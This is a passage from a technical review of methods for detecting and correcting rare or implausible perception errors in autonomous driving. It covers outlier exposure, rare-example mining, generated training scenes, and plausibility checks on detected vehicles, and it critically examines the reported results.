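Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2020), in *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, used outlier exposure on networks that already performed well on Cityscapes. Their foreign examples came from COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. They removed small images and all images that contained people, cars, traffic lights or other Cityscapes objects, which left 46,751. They then retrained their main network, a version of DeepLab, for four passes through the 2,975 Cityscapes training images, adding 297 random COCO images to each pass. The network therefore saw at most 1,188 foreign images, or 2.5% of those available.

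The training loss, which is the number that training tries to make small, has two parts:

*L = (1 − λ) L_in + λ L_out*

*L_in = −ln p(y)*

*L_out = −(1/q) Σ_k ln p(k)*

*L_in* is the usual loss for Cityscapes pixels, which is small when the network gives the correct class *y* a high probability. *L_out* applies to foreign pixels, which have no correct class, so it averages over all *q* classes. The weight *λ*, which was 0.9 for the main network, balances the two losses.

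With 19 classes, *L_out* is lowest, at 2.94, when every class has the same probability, 5.3%. If the network labels a foreign pixel "road" with 98% confidence and divides the rest equally among the other classes, *L_out* is 6.4. Training changes each raw score in proportion to the difference between the class's current probability and its target. For this pixel, it strongly lowers the road score (98% against a target of 5.3%) and slightly raises each of the other 18 scores (0.1% against 5.3%). The scores stop changing when all the probabilities are equal, which is also where entropy is highest.

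The table shows results on the Lost & Found test images, with entropy as the anomaly score. DualGCN is a weaker network that Chan and colleagues retrained with a smaller *λ*. The last column is the mean IoU on ordinary Cityscapes images. All values are percentages.

| Network | Average precision | FPR95 | Ordinary accuracy (mean IoU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLab, original | 46 | 35 | 90 |
| DeepLab, retrained | 76 | 9 | 89 |
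| DualGCN, original | 36 | 30 | 80 |
| DualGCN, retrained | 51 | 12 | 76 |

With outlier exposure, DeepLab improved greatly and lost one point of ordinary accuracy, but DualGCN improved less and lost four points. The loss of accuracy therefore has to be measured for each network. Retraining also cannot remove the extreme confidence that Hein and colleagues proved for scaled-up inputs, although images of ordinary brightness matter more for a camera.

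### Removing the false alarms

Retraining can also raise the entropy of ordinary pixels, so Chan and colleagues added a filter based on logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. The system first groups neighbouring pixels whose entropy exceeds a threshold into patches. The filter then estimates whether each patch overlaps a real foreign object, using the mean and variance of several uncertainty measures and the patch's size and shape. A large patch with uniformly high entropy is more likely to be a real object than a thin line of uncertain pixels along a kerb.

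Chan and colleagues counted errors at several entropy thresholds. For each version of DeepLab, the table shows the threshold with the highest F1 score, which reflects both missed objects and false alarms. It leaves out thresholds so low that they noticeably reduced ordinary accuracy.

| Version | False alarms | Missed objects | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 158 | 1,084 | 1,242 |
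| Retrained network | 327 | 613 | 940 |
| Original network with filter | 412 | 302 | 714 |
| Retrained network with filter | 290 | 308 | 598 |

Chan and colleagues emphasize that their full method makes 52% fewer errors than the original network. The filter alone can achieve most of this improvement because it makes a much lower entropy threshold usable. Once the filter is in place, retraining reduces false alarms by about 30% but does not reduce the number of missed objects.

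These counts are probably optimistic. The researchers fitted the filter to patches from the Lost & Found test images, leaving out one patch at a time for testing, so the filter had already learned from the same kinds of roads and objects. They also counted an object as found if a patch overlapped it by a single pixel. Even so, 290 false alarms in 1,203 images is about one for every four images, or more than two per second at ten frames per second.

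### Do the training objects resemble the test objects?

A network may learn to recognize the foreign objects it has seen instead of learning to be unsure about anything unfamiliar. In that case, good test results would depend on the test objects resembling the training objects. Chan and colleagues acknowledge some resemblance, since the test images contain dogs and the COCO images contain cats. They consider other test objects, such as pylons, bloated plastic bags and pieces of styrofoam, to be truly unknown. But their scores combine both groups, so readers cannot tell from them how much the resemblance helped.

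de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues (2024), in *Placing Objects in Context via Inpainting for Out-of-distribution Segmentation*, provide a more direct test. Their method, POC, adds a chosen object to a street photograph in four steps:

1. A segmentation model that accepts text descriptions finds a suitable area, such as "the road", and the method picks a random region within it.
2. Stable Diffusion, an image-generation model, paints the object into that region from a short description.
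3. The segmentation model marks the new object's pixels. If it cannot find the object, the method discards the image.
4. The method blends the object into the original photograph but keeps nearby changes such as shadows.

The first step is meant to prevent scenes that are themselves implausible, such as a cat in mid-air. When de Jorge and colleagues showed people pairs of images, the participants preferred the guided position in 43% of cases and a random one in 18%, with no clear preference in the rest.

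The researchers generated test images with 25 kinds of foreign object, then compared networks trained on the same 25 kinds with networks trained on generated objects from the COCO classes. They tested two anomaly detection methods, Mask2Anomaly and RPL, on three sets of test images each. Training on the same 25 kinds gave the higher average precision in only three of the six comparisons, which suggests that resemblance between training and test objects is not decisive.

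On the generated Cityscapes images, Mask2Anomaly's average precision was 35.4% when it was trained without foreign objects, 93.9% when it was trained with objects cut out of COCO photographs, and 95.8% when it was trained with the same kinds of object as in the test. Almost all of the gain was therefore possible without matching the kinds of object to those in the test. The training with COCO objects also used no generated images, so traces left by the image generator cannot explain that gain.

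The comparison is imperfect because the COCO set contained 80 kinds of object, and its greater variety may have offset a real advantage of matching. A better test would use the same number of kinds in both training sets. Everyday objects also resemble one another in ways that class names do not capture, so good results on dumped furniture and wild animals are weaker evidence of how a network would handle something like a collapsed bridge.

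#### Results on real photographs

De Jorge and colleagues also tested the training sets on real photographs from Lost & Found and the anomaly track of SegmentMeIfYouCan. The "street objects" in the table are the 25 kinds of object from their generated tests. All values are percentages.

| Foreign objects in training | Lost & Found, average precision: Mask2Anomaly | RPL | RbA | Anomaly track, FPR95: Mask2Anomaly | RPL | RbA |
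|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8 | 1.6 | 61.0 | 3.9 | 39.6 | 86.4 |
| COCO objects, pasted | 64.5 | 58.4 | 70.9 | 3.3 | 18.1 | 5.4 |
| COCO classes, generated | 73.0 | 69.2 | 78.9 | 8.4 | 46.8 | 5.0 |
| Street objects, generated | 68.8 | 74.2 | 76.7 | 2.1 | 26.9 | 4.4 |

On Lost & Found, whose images closely resemble those in Cityscapes, both generated sets gave better results than pasted objects for all three methods. On the more varied anomaly track, Mask2Anomaly and RPL produced more false alarms when trained on generated COCO classes than when trained without foreign objects.

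De Jorge and colleagues suggest that realistic training images help less in unfamiliar surroundings. They found that foreign objects receive high anomaly scores almost everywhere, but ordinary pixels also score higher in unfamiliar places. Training on images of realistic foreign objects in Cityscapes streets may therefore help a vehicle that stays in similar streets more than one that drives somewhere new.

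#### Methods that need few or no foreign objects

Some developers avoid choosing foreign objects for training as far as possible. *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes* (2021) warns that a detector may overfit to the objects in one outlier dataset. Its method leaves the segmentation network unchanged and uses a second network to generate a street image from the predicted labels. If the segmentation network labelled a crate as road, the generated image should show bare asphalt there, and a third network can detect the difference from the original photograph.

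Only the third network learns from foreign objects, which come from the "void" class of the street images. According to *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes*, an earlier version that used only artificially altered label maps was not robust enough. Chan and colleagues, however, found in their experiments that methods that trained segmentation networks on void objects failed to generalize to Lost & Found, and they attribute this to a lack of variety.

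In the paper's own comparison on Lost & Found, the retrained DeepLab had an average precision of 76%. The best method that used no foreign objects in training reached 55% by running the same network several times with random parts switched off. A method that recreates the image reached 41%.

Newer networks reduce this difference in some tests. On the obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan, de Jorge and colleagues measured an average precision of 95.9% for RbA trained without foreign objects and 98.4% with generated ones. But on the anomaly track, training with foreign objects reduced its FPR95 from 86.4% to about 5%. Without them, a few unusual pixels probably received very low anomaly scores, as some lidar points did in DriveOSS. Outlier exposure therefore still seems worthwhile, especially for objects that a network confuses most with its known classes.

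### Finding rare examples in recorded drives

Outlier exposure can lower a network's confidence in its prediction for a crate, but it does not train the network to recognise crates. In the product of risk factors, it mainly lowers *u*, the chance that an implausible output goes unnoticed. Lowering *p*, the chance of such an output, requires the network to make fewer mistakes, which labelled examples can achieve for rare objects of a known class.

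If an entire class is rare, developers can count its labels and train the network on its examples more often. They can also change how they interpret the output. Chan (2022), in *Detecting Anything Overlooked in Semantic Segmentation*, proposes a rule that amounts to dividing each class's probability by its share of the training data. Suppose a network gives a pixel a 60% probability of being road and a 5% probability of being a person. If 35% of the training pixels are road and 1% are people, the results are 1.7 for road and 5 for person, so the pixel is labelled "person". The rule misses fewer people but causes more false alarms, which Chan again reduces with a filter.

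Label counts don't help identify a rare object when it is an unusual member of a common class, such as a flatbed trailer among vehicles. Jiang, Najibi and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, developed a way to find such objects at Waymo. They ran a lidar-based detector on a large collection of unlabelled recordings to draw boxes around the objects it found. For each box, they extracted the detector's internal features, reduced them to ten numbers, and estimated how common similar features were.

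The estimate comes from a normalizing flow, a network that learns a reversible transformation from the features *x* to values *z* that follow a simple bell-shaped distribution. The density of the features is then

*ln p(x) = ln p(z) + ln |det(dz/dx)|*

The last term corrects for how much the transformation stretches or compresses the space around *x*. The rarity score is −ln *p(x)*. If *x* has only one feature and the flow has learned *z* = (*x* − 5)/2, a typical vehicle at *x* = 5 has *z* = 0 and a rarity score of 1.6. A vehicle at *x* = 13 has *z* = 4 and a score of 9.6, so a person labels it first.

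#### Rare is not the same as uncertain

A more common approach is to label the objects about which a network is most uncertain. Developers can estimate this uncertainty by training several detectors and measuring how much their confidence differs. Jiang and colleagues argue that this measure mixes two causes of disagreement. The detectors may disagree because they have seen few similar objects, which more examples can fix. They may also disagree because an object is far away or mostly hidden, in which case more examples help little because the sensor data lacks the information needed to detect it.

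To separate the two, they also tested a version that measures disagreement among five detectors but ignores objects more than 50 metres away or with 200 or fewer lidar points. The remaining objects should mostly be rare ones that the sensor captured clearly.

#### What the selected labels achieved

Jiang and colleagues used the Waymo Open Dataset, which has 1,150 scenes of 20 seconds each. Their detector started with human labels for 10% of the training data. Each selection method could then choose 1,268 tracks for humans to label, about 3% of those remaining, and the detector labelled the rest. A track is one object followed through a scene. They used vehicles longer than seven metres as the test case for rare objects. All values in the table are percentages.

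| Tracks selected for human labelling | Large vehicles among them | Average precision, all vehicles | Average precision, large vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 85.4 | 35.0 |
| Random | 2.6 | 87.3 | 35.5 |
| Most disagreement | 13.7 | 86.9 | 35.3 |
| Most disagreement, without distant or sparse objects | 24.6 | 88.6 | 47.8 |
| Rarest features | 30.6 | 88.2 | 48.3 |

Compared with random selection, choosing examples with the rarest features raised average precision by 12.8 points for large vehicles and slightly for all vehicles. Selecting by disagreement found five times as many large vehicles as random selection but did not improve their detection, probably because many were too distant or well hidden to help much in training. Even a method that used the true labels to select the detector's mistakes reached only 34.1% average precision for large vehicles.

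Jiang and colleagues then replaced the detector's own labels with those of a more powerful offline program. This alone raised average precision for large vehicles from 35.0% to 41.9%. Adding human labels for the 3% of tracks that were rarest and clearly visible raised it to 57.1%. Labelling 6% of tracks this way raised it to 61.2%, slightly above the 60.2% of a detector trained entirely on human labels. Choosing tracks well can therefore avoid most of the human labelling, although this result also depends on the offline program.

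Simply selecting the largest predicted boxes gave 49.8% for large vehicles, better than selecting the rarest features, but only 86.5% for all vehicles. Size is a crude measure of rarity, so the experiment cannot show how much selecting the rarest features would help with vehicles that are rare for other reasons. The rarest tracks also included some wrongly labelled boxes, so people have to check what the method finds.

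A more serious limitation is that the method scores only objects that the detector has drawn a box around. If the detector misses a chain across a driveway in every frame, the chain gets no rarity score, so the method never selects it for labelling. The dataset is also only about six hours long. Jiang and colleagues note that larger datasets would be more informative, and many of the scenes behind the robotaxi recalls would probably not occur even once in six hours.

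### Generating scenes that nobody recorded

If a fleet has not recorded a particular kind of object, developers can generate examples. De Jorge and colleagues used POC to add six kinds of animal to Cityscapes images. They trained three segmentation networks on the edited images and tested them on real photographs of those animals from the Pascal dataset. None of the networks had seen a real animal during this training.

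| Network | Mean IoU after training on generated animals | Mean IoU after training on real animals |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLab | 30.4% | 80.6% |
| ConvNeXt | 65.5% | 94.4% |
| Segmenter | 92.4% | 94.8% |

Generated animals were almost as useful as real ones for Segmenter but much less useful for DeepLab. DeepLab also did worse than Segmenter on Pascal photographs of cars and people when both had trained only on ordinary Cityscapes images, so its problem was partly a general difficulty with unfamiliar photographs. It had also trained on fewer images than Segmenter before the experiment. A developer therefore has to train the intended network on the generated data and test it on real images.

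#### Completing dashcam videos

Driving systems usually need video from several synchronized cameras, but many recordings of rare events come from a single dashcam. *OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates the missing views. It first estimates the camera's movement from the video. A video-generation model then creates five side and rear views, using earlier front-camera frames for places the car has already passed. The rare event is real, but the model invents everything the front camera never captured.

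The researchers used these videos to train Alpamayo R1, a network that drives from camera images, and tested it in a simulator called AlpaSim. The original network collided in 58.8% of the test scenes. Training on 10,000 randomly chosen drives reduced this to 11.1%, with an average driving score of 0.716. When real multi-camera recordings of rare events were added, the network had no collisions and scored 0.764. When partly generated versions replaced these recordings, it again had no collisions and scored 0.748.

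The generated views thus seem nearly as useful as real ones, but the test was very small. The collision rates after the additional training are consistent with a total of 18 scenes, so the drop from 11.1% to zero would be only two collisions. With the generated views, the score rose from 0.659 to 0.747 at complex intersections but fell slightly for cyclists, uncommon vehicles and work zones. The random drives account for most of the reduction in collisions. The rare recordings were added to those drives, so a fair comparison would need to add the same number of random drives instead.

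#### Generating crashes and spinning cars

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) go further in *ReinDriveGen* and change what happens in a recording. Their system combines lidar scans from a Waymo recording into a coloured three-dimensional scene and fills in the unseen sides of each vehicle. A user can then make a car spin or send a cyclist across its path. The system renders the edited scene as a rough video, and a generation model turns this into a realistic one.

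Like the networks it is meant to help, the generator learned from normal driving, so a spinning car is an unusual input and the vehicles it generates become distorted. Because no real video of the edited scene exists to correct it, Zhang and colleagues generate 16 versions of each scene, use a separate network to compare the vehicles in pairs of versions, and train the generator to produce videos more like the versions that network rates higher. They trained that network to make these comparisons using videos whose quality they had deliberately reduced to different degrees.

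Zhang and colleagues report clearly better vehicles in edited scenes. However, the preference network scores cropped images of individual vehicles, so it rewards realistic appearance rather than physically correct movement. A spinning car could look convincing in every frame but slide in a way that is impossible with real tyres. Better-looking videos also do not show that a detector trained on them makes fewer confident errors on real roads.

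### Whether more driving data is enough

Developers could avoid much of this selection and generation if ordinary driving data eventually covered the rare cases. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) used NVIDIA's internal recordings to study how the amount of training data affects networks that predict the car's own path for the next three seconds from three camera images. They repeatedly doubled the dataset, from 16 to 8,192 hours, and kept the mixture of road types, weather and lighting the same.

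A common model of such experiments is a power law, in which the error is proportional to *xᶜ*, where *x* is the amount of data and *c* is a negative number. If *c* is −0.1, for example, each doubling of the data reduces the error by about 7%, and halving the error requires 1,024 times as much data. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) describes the gains that Naumann and colleagues found as roughly log-linear, meaning that each doubling adds about the same improvement. It also cites Baniodeh and colleagues (2025) and Zheng and colleagues (2024), who found power laws in other studies of driving data. Naumann and colleagues also report that larger networks improved faster once the datasets were large, whether the car was staying in its lane, changing lanes or turning.

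These trends describe mostly ordinary driving. In Naumann and colleagues' data, 91.8% of the examples show a car keeping to its lane and 3% show a lane change. A scene that occurs once in 1,000 hours would appear about eight times in their largest dataset and probably not at all in the smaller ones. Even if the network failed in every such scene, the average error would barely change. The researchers deliberately did not study which parts of the data were most informative, so we cannot tell from their results how many hours of ordinary driving could replace one hour of rare scenes.

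Zheng and colleagues found that adding rare scenarios was more effective than adding randomly chosen ones, according to *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026). Jiang and colleagues' results for large vehicles are consistent with this. But *OpenLongTail* shows that more rare data does not always help. When Liu and colleagues added rare scenes from a second collection, published by Waymo, the driving scores were 0.736 and 0.748, no better than with the first collection alone, and the collision rate rose from zero to 5.6%. That increase represents one collision in 18 test scenes, so it may be due to chance.

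## Detected vehicles that physics rules out

An object detector will sometimes draw a box where no vehicle could be, no matter how carefully developers choose the training data. A plausibility check can catch the box afterwards, which lowers *u*, the chance that an implausible output goes unnoticed. Object detection suits such checks because a three-dimensional box has a definite position, size and orientation, which a program can compare with the height of the road, data from another sensor or the behaviour of nearby traffic.

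The main danger of a false box is needless braking, the hazard behind the low safety rating by Pavlitska and colleagues. Vivekanandan, Maier and Zöllner (2022), in *Plausibility Verification For 3D Object Detectors Using Energy-Based Optimization*, warn that it can cause sudden jerks and rear-end collisions. If an automated car travelling at 50 km/h stops hard for a vehicle that does not exist, a driver behind at the same speed who brakes equally hard one second later needs 14 metres more road. A gap of 10 metres would be too short. Uber was concerned about such manoeuvres, so it suppressed emergency braking for one second in the software involved in the Tempe crash. A reliable check could remove false detections without delaying the response to real vehicles.

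### Four energies for one box

Vivekanandan and colleagues' checker examines boxes from MonoRUn, a network that estimates three-dimensional boxes from a single camera image. The checker runs alongside the network, handles only cars, and also uses lidar points, which MonoRUn does not need for its predictions. For each box it calculates four numbers, called energies. Each energy measures how far the box departs from one expectation about cars, with zero meaning perfect agreement.

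Two of the energies require an estimate of the ground. The checker obtains this with RANSAC, a method that repeatedly fits a plane to a few random points and keeps the plane that most of the other points support. The height energy is the squared gap between the bottom of the box and the ground:

*E_height = (z − h/2 − g)²*

Here *z* is the height of the box's centre, *h* is the box's height, and *g* is the height of the ground below it. If the centre is at 2.4 metres, the box is 1.5 metres high and the ground is at zero, the gap is 2.4 − 0.75 − 0 = 1.65 metres and the energy is 2.72. For a car of the same height on the road, the centre is at 0.75 metres and the energy is zero.

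The tilt energy measures whether the box stands upright on the ground:

*E_tilt = (1 − b · n)²*

The vector *b* points in the box's upward direction, and *n* points perpendicular to the ground. Both have length 1, so their dot product *b · n* is the cosine of the angle between them. It equals 1 for an upright box and 0 for a box on its side.

The checker rejects a box if one of these energies exceeds 0.5, which corresponds to a gap of 71 centimetres or a tilt of 73 degrees. The table applies this threshold to five invented boxes, each 1.5 metres high. The car on its side is 1.8 metres wide, so its centre is 0.9 metres above the road.

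| Box | Gap in the formula | Height energy | Tilt | Tilt energy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car on the road | 0 m | 0 | 0° | 0 | accepts |
| Floating box | 1.65 m | 2.72 | 0° | 0 | rejects |
| Box with two wheels in the air | 0 m | 0 | 20° | 0.004 | accepts |
| Real car on the upper deck of a transporter | 2 m | 4 | 0° | 0 | rejects |
| Real car on its side | 0.15 m | 0.02 | 90° | 1 | rejects |

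The result also depends on the ground estimate. The checker models the road as one flat plane. If the slope of that plane is wrong by 3%, a car 30 metres ahead can appear to be 0.9 metres above the ground. Its height energy is then 0.81, so the checker rejects a real car on an ordinary hill.

The other two energies compare the box with sensor data. For the outline energy, a separate network, Mask R-CNN, marks the pixels that belong to each car. The checker projects a three-dimensional car shape into the image and calculates −ln *p* for each pixel, where *p* is the probability that Mask R-CNN gives to "car" inside the projected outline and to "background" outside it. This value is 0.05 when *p* is 95% and rises to 3.0 when *p* is 5%, which means that Mask R-CNN disagrees with the outline. The energy is the average of these values over all pixels in the region.

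The shape energy measures how well the lidar points inside the box fit the surface of a car. The checker starts with an average car shape from a collection of computer models and takes the mean squared distance between the points and that shape's surface. If every point is 10 centimetres from the surface, the energy is about 0.01. Large distances count for less than their square, so a few stray points do not dominate the result.

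A box in slightly the wrong place may still belong to a real car, so the checker tries to improve the fit before it makes a final decision. It moves and turns the shape, and varies its proportions, to minimize a weighted sum:

*E = 0.5 E_outline + 10 E_shape + 5 E_height + 5 E_tilt*

It then repeats the fit with weights that emphasize contact with the ground. For a real car, this hardly changes the shape energy, because the best position already had the wheels on the road. If MonoRUn has labelled a truck as a car, the average car shape may fit part of the truck well at first. Forcing the shape onto the ground makes the fit worse and raises the shape energy, which reveals the error.

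### What the checker achieved

Vivekanandan and colleagues tested the checker on KITTI, a set of driving recordings from Karlsruhe. They report that it raised MonoRUn's average precision by a wide margin and greatly reduced false detections, but they do not state how many false detections it removed or how many real cars it rejected. Readers cannot work out these numbers from the gain in average precision, because different combinations of removed errors and rejected cars can produce the same score. The paper shows two real cars that the checker rejected, one because movement had distorted the lidar points and the other because noise had broken up the car's shape.

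Two methods remove false detections by checking lidar boxes against camera images. Zhang, Rogozan and Bensrhair (2021), in *Cross-modal verification for 3D object detection*, removed more than 50% of false detections by classifying the part of the image that each box covers. *VaLID* (2024) reports removing an average of 63.9%, and general-purpose camera models worked as well for this as one trained on the same driving data. Comparing sensors can therefore remove many false boxes, but a third or more may remain.

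Part of the gain over MonoRUn probably comes from the lidar data, which the checker uses but the detector does not. A detector that uses both camera and lidar data would be a fairer comparison. The checker considered only boxes within 30 metres ahead or behind and 15 metres to either side, and it is unclear whether the results for MonoRUn alone have the same limits.

The 0.5 threshold comes from an artificial test. Vivekanandan and colleagues took boxes from nuScenes, another driving dataset, and randomly moved some, including upwards, to create a balanced mix of correct and incorrect boxes. A threshold that separates these boxes well may do worse on the subtler errors of a real detector. Neither this test nor the one on KITTI focused on unusual scenes.

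The outline energy has another weakness in such scenes because it depends on a second neural network, Mask R-CNN. If Mask R-CNN finds no car where a box is, the checker treats the box as false, so it rejects an unusual car that MonoRUn detects correctly but Mask R-CNN misses. Vivekanandan and colleagues note that Mask R-CNN needs retraining for the conditions in which the vehicle will drive, so the developer has to collect suitable data for the checker too.

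The checker is also slow. It takes an average of 680 milliseconds per box on an ordinary processor, and a car at 50 km/h travels more than nine metres in that time. Checking ten boxes one after another would take almost seven seconds. The height and tilt tests run first partly to avoid this delay, and parallel processing or a graphics card could shorten it, but the full version was far from ready for emergency braking.

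### Wheels, windows and arms

A different kind of check examines whether the contents of a box match its label. Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Model-Agnostic Plausibility Verification for 2D Object Detectors*, developed one for flat boxes in camera images:

1. The program cuts the contents of the box out of the image.
2. A filter converts the cutout into a map of edges that changes little with colour and lighting.
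3. A small network estimates whether each of ten parts is visible. The parts are head, arm, torso, leg and hand for a person, and wheel, window, headlight, door and licence plate for a car.
4. Another small network predicts the class from these ten estimates alone. If its answer differs from the detector's label, the program raises an alarm.

An engineer can see what triggered an alarm, such as a supposed car with no wheels or windows. But the method examines only the cutout, so it would probably accept a floating car, whose wheels and windows are visible. The height test has the opposite weakness, since it would accept a car-sized box around a bush beside the road.

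Keser and colleagues first tested whether the method could catch boxes that contained no object of the predicted class. They used YOLOv5, a widely used detector, on COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs. The method caught only 4% of about 3,000 such boxes for people and 12% of those for cars. The researchers inspected more than 50 of the missed cases and found that most resulted from missing or inaccurate labels. Some of the supposed errors were therefore real people or cars, so the true detection rate is uncertain.

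For a second test, they used KITTI and the SqueezeDet detector, and counted a box as false if it overlapped too little with a real object. They also fine-tuned the checking network on boxes SqueezeDet drew in about 3,700 training images, with the false boxes labeled. All values in the table are percentages.

| Class | Version | Alarms that were justified | False boxes caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Original | 96 | 7 |
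| Car | Fine-tuned | 81 | 56 |
| Pedestrian | Original | 83 | 1 |
| Pedestrian | Fine-tuned | 72 | 95 |

For every 100 false pedestrian boxes, the fine-tuned version raises 95 justified alarms and about 37 unjustified ones. If the vehicle deleted every box with an alarm, it would remove the 95 false boxes but also lose about 37 correct detections of pedestrians. For every 100 false car boxes, it would remove 56 and lose about 13 correct ones.

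Fine-tuning also weakens one of the method's main advantages. Keser and colleagues wanted a check that works with any detector, because a check designed for one network may need changes after every update. But the version that performed well had learned from SqueezeDet's mistakes, and they did not test it on another detector.

The study did not include rare scenes or objects. The closest test added artificial fog, snow, frost, noise and similar disturbances to ordinary images, and measured only the checking network. That network recognised people in 65% to 86% of the disturbed images with the edge filter, and in 33% to 35% without it. This is good evidence that the filter helps in bad weather or with a poor camera. A person in an unusual costume or a car under a tarpaulin is a different problem, because the expected parts may not be visible.

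### The radar echo that a vehicle should produce

A box can also be in the right place but point in the wrong direction. A car that travels 20 metres at five degrees off its predicted heading ends up 1.7 metres to the side of its forecast position, which can change whether the automated vehicle predicts a collision. The preprint *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* (Engert, Zaumseil and Brandmeier, 2026) uses the physics of radar to correct such errors.

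A network first uses a single radar measurement to draw a box where it predicts a vehicle. The program divides the outer 30 centimetres of the box into 10-centimetre squares and works out which sides face the radar. It then calculates the reflections that a car there should produce. Their strength depends on the angle of each surface and falls with the fourth power of distance, so a reflection is one sixteenth as strong at twice the distance. The program adds extra reflections near the wheels, because the parts of a rolling wheel move at speeds from zero to twice that of the car, and the radar can separate these speeds.

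The program compares the expected reflections with the measured ones using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one distribution would have to move, and how far, to turn it into the other. It turns the box in one-degree steps, up to ten degrees either side of the network's heading, and calculates the distance for the position, number and strength of the reflections at each of the 21 headings. It then scales each of the three distances from 0 to 1 across the headings, adds them up, and chooses the heading with the lowest total. In one example, the network's heading had a total of about 1.7, and the heading with the lowest total was six degrees away.

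The table gives the results for 1,192 radar frames that Engert and colleagues had not used to develop the method.

| Measure | Network alone | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Mean heading error | 3.50° | 2.84° |
| Root mean square error | 5.28° | 4.29° |
| Frames with an error of at least 5° | 23.7% | 15.9% |
| Error that 95% of frames stay below | 11.2° | 9.4° |

Both average errors fell by about 19%. The drop in large errors matters more for safety, but roughly one frame in six still had an error of five degrees or more.

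The method also changes headings that are already correct. When Engert and colleagues gave it the true position and heading of the car in 7,324 other frames, it still turned the box by 3.35 degrees on average, almost as much as the network's own mean error in the test. The combination worked better than the network alone, but a developer might improve it further by correcting a heading only when the evidence for a change is strong.

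The method compares 21 headings of the same box and finds the one with the lowest total mismatch. One heading always has the lowest total, however poor the match, so the method does not determine whether the vehicle exists, despite its name. It also cannot correct a box that points backwards, because it turns the box by at most ten degrees. Adding an absolute limit on the mismatch could allow it to detect false vehicles, but this would need its own evaluation.

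The test did not include unusual scenes. Engert and colleagues recorded one car indoors with a stationary radar with a range of 25 metres, and used the same car to train the network and to evaluate the correction. The car's path and braking varied, but there were no trailers, damaged vehicles or other road users. The physical model used to calculate the expected echo assumes a rectangular vehicle with wheels in the usual places, so a car on its roof would fit neither that model nor the network's training data.

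### Rules about what other drivers are doing

In *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning*, Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues (2026) check a vehicle's perception against the behaviour of surrounding traffic. If several cars change lanes at the same place and no intersection explains it, there is probably an obstacle ahead. If cross traffic is moving through an intersection, the vehicle's traffic light is probably red.

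They wrote these rules as a logic program and tested it in CARLA, a driving simulator. Neural networks turn the images from six cameras into an overhead map and classify each nearby car's action, such as turning right or changing lanes. The program then groups cars that do the same thing in the same area within 20 seconds. If the group's behaviour conflicts with the perception network's output, the program changes that output to fit the group's behaviour.

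The rules helped most where the network was weakest. In a simulated town with 200 other vehicles, they raised the share of red lights the system recognised from 10% to 84%, and overall accuracy from 26% to 81%. In another town with 100 vehicles, accuracy rose only from 35% to 41%. A good traffic-light detector would gain much less, because it has far less room to improve than one that misses 90% of red lights. The rules were sometimes wrong, with an accuracy as low as 70%, and could overrule correct outputs.

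For stopped vehicles that blocked a lane, the system with rules achieved 100% accuracy in all four recordings, while the network alone found the obstruction in 23% to 93% of frames. But every frame in these recordings contained an obstruction, and the cars always changed lanes around it. A program that always reported an obstruction would also have achieved 100%, so the test doesn't measure false alarms.

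A later experiment by Kimbrell and colleagues is the most relevant here because it used unusual inputs: animals on the road that were absent from the network's training data. It applied the rules only when the network's uncertainty was high. The network alone detected none of the animals. With the rules, the system detected them in 29% of the frames containing an animal in one town and 33% in the other, without any false alarms. The published percentages would fit about 100 frames per town, with an animal in six or seven of them and two correct detections in each town. The result is promising, but the sample is much too small to estimate a reliable detection rate.

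Kimbrell and colleagues attribute the remaining misses to the uncertainty estimate, which did not always activate the rules. Running the rules continuously would avoid this, but it would take more computation and could cause more false alarms. They have not yet tested the method on real roads, where drivers also change lanes together to reach an exit or let an ambulance pass. Each such case needs its own exception in the program.

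### Objects that have no box

The checks for MonoRUn, YOLOv5 and radar all begin with a detection, so they cannot find a car that the network missed. The commonsense rules can reveal an undetected obstacle when a group of cars swerves to avoid it. But they need other traffic, and a road at night may have none.

Keser proposes two other solutions in his doctoral plan. One is to build the check into the detector, where it could examine the network's internal features even when the detector outputs no box. The other is to combine views from several vehicles or sensors, so that an object hidden from one may be visible to another. The plan contains no results for either.

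Comparing sensors is the more developed approach. *A Plausibility-based Fault Detection Method for High-level Fusion Perception Systems* (Geissler, Unnervik and Paulitsch, 2020) describes a method for a network of roadside sensors that supports automated vehicles. The method records an inconsistency when one sensor reports an object that another sensor should also detect but does not. This can expose missed objects as well as false ones, but it does not show which sensor is wrong.

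*FOMO-3D* (2026) presents a detector that combines lidar with large pretrained camera models. In one scene, a lidar-only detector missed an adult and a construction worker and reported a bicycle that did not exist. The combined detector found both people and did not report the bicycle. In another scene, the camera model produced many duplicate detections of the same construction workers, and some of them remained in the final output. These are selected examples, so they do not show how often such results occur.

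Agreement between sensors is also weaker evidence if they can make the same mistake. *Ghost-FWL* (2026) describes how reflections in glass create "ghost" people and vehicles in lidar data, which a detector may place behind the glass. A camera can record the same reflection, so a ghost car in a shop window might have the outline and shape of a car, with wheels at road level, and pass all four tests of the energy-based checker. Both sensors can also miss a real object, such as a thin chain across a driveway, because it may return few lidar points and cover few pixels.

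### Real objects that break the rules

A check can also wrongly reject a real object, such as a lorry on its side. This error can be worse than the false detection the check is supposed to prevent. Braking for a lorry that does not exist may cause a rear-end collision, but if the check rejects a real lorry, the vehicle may hit it at full speed.

The problem also affects ordinary cars. In the benchmarks, a box that overlaps too little with a real car counts as false, so removing it improves the score. On the road, that box may be the vehicle's only detection of the car. Suppose a camera-based detector places a car at 10 metres when it is 20 metres away. The checker finds almost no lidar points inside the box and rejects it, even though the car exists. It would be better to move the box to the lidar points at 20 metres. Engert and colleagues' method is safer in this respect, because it corrects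 boxes and never deletes them.

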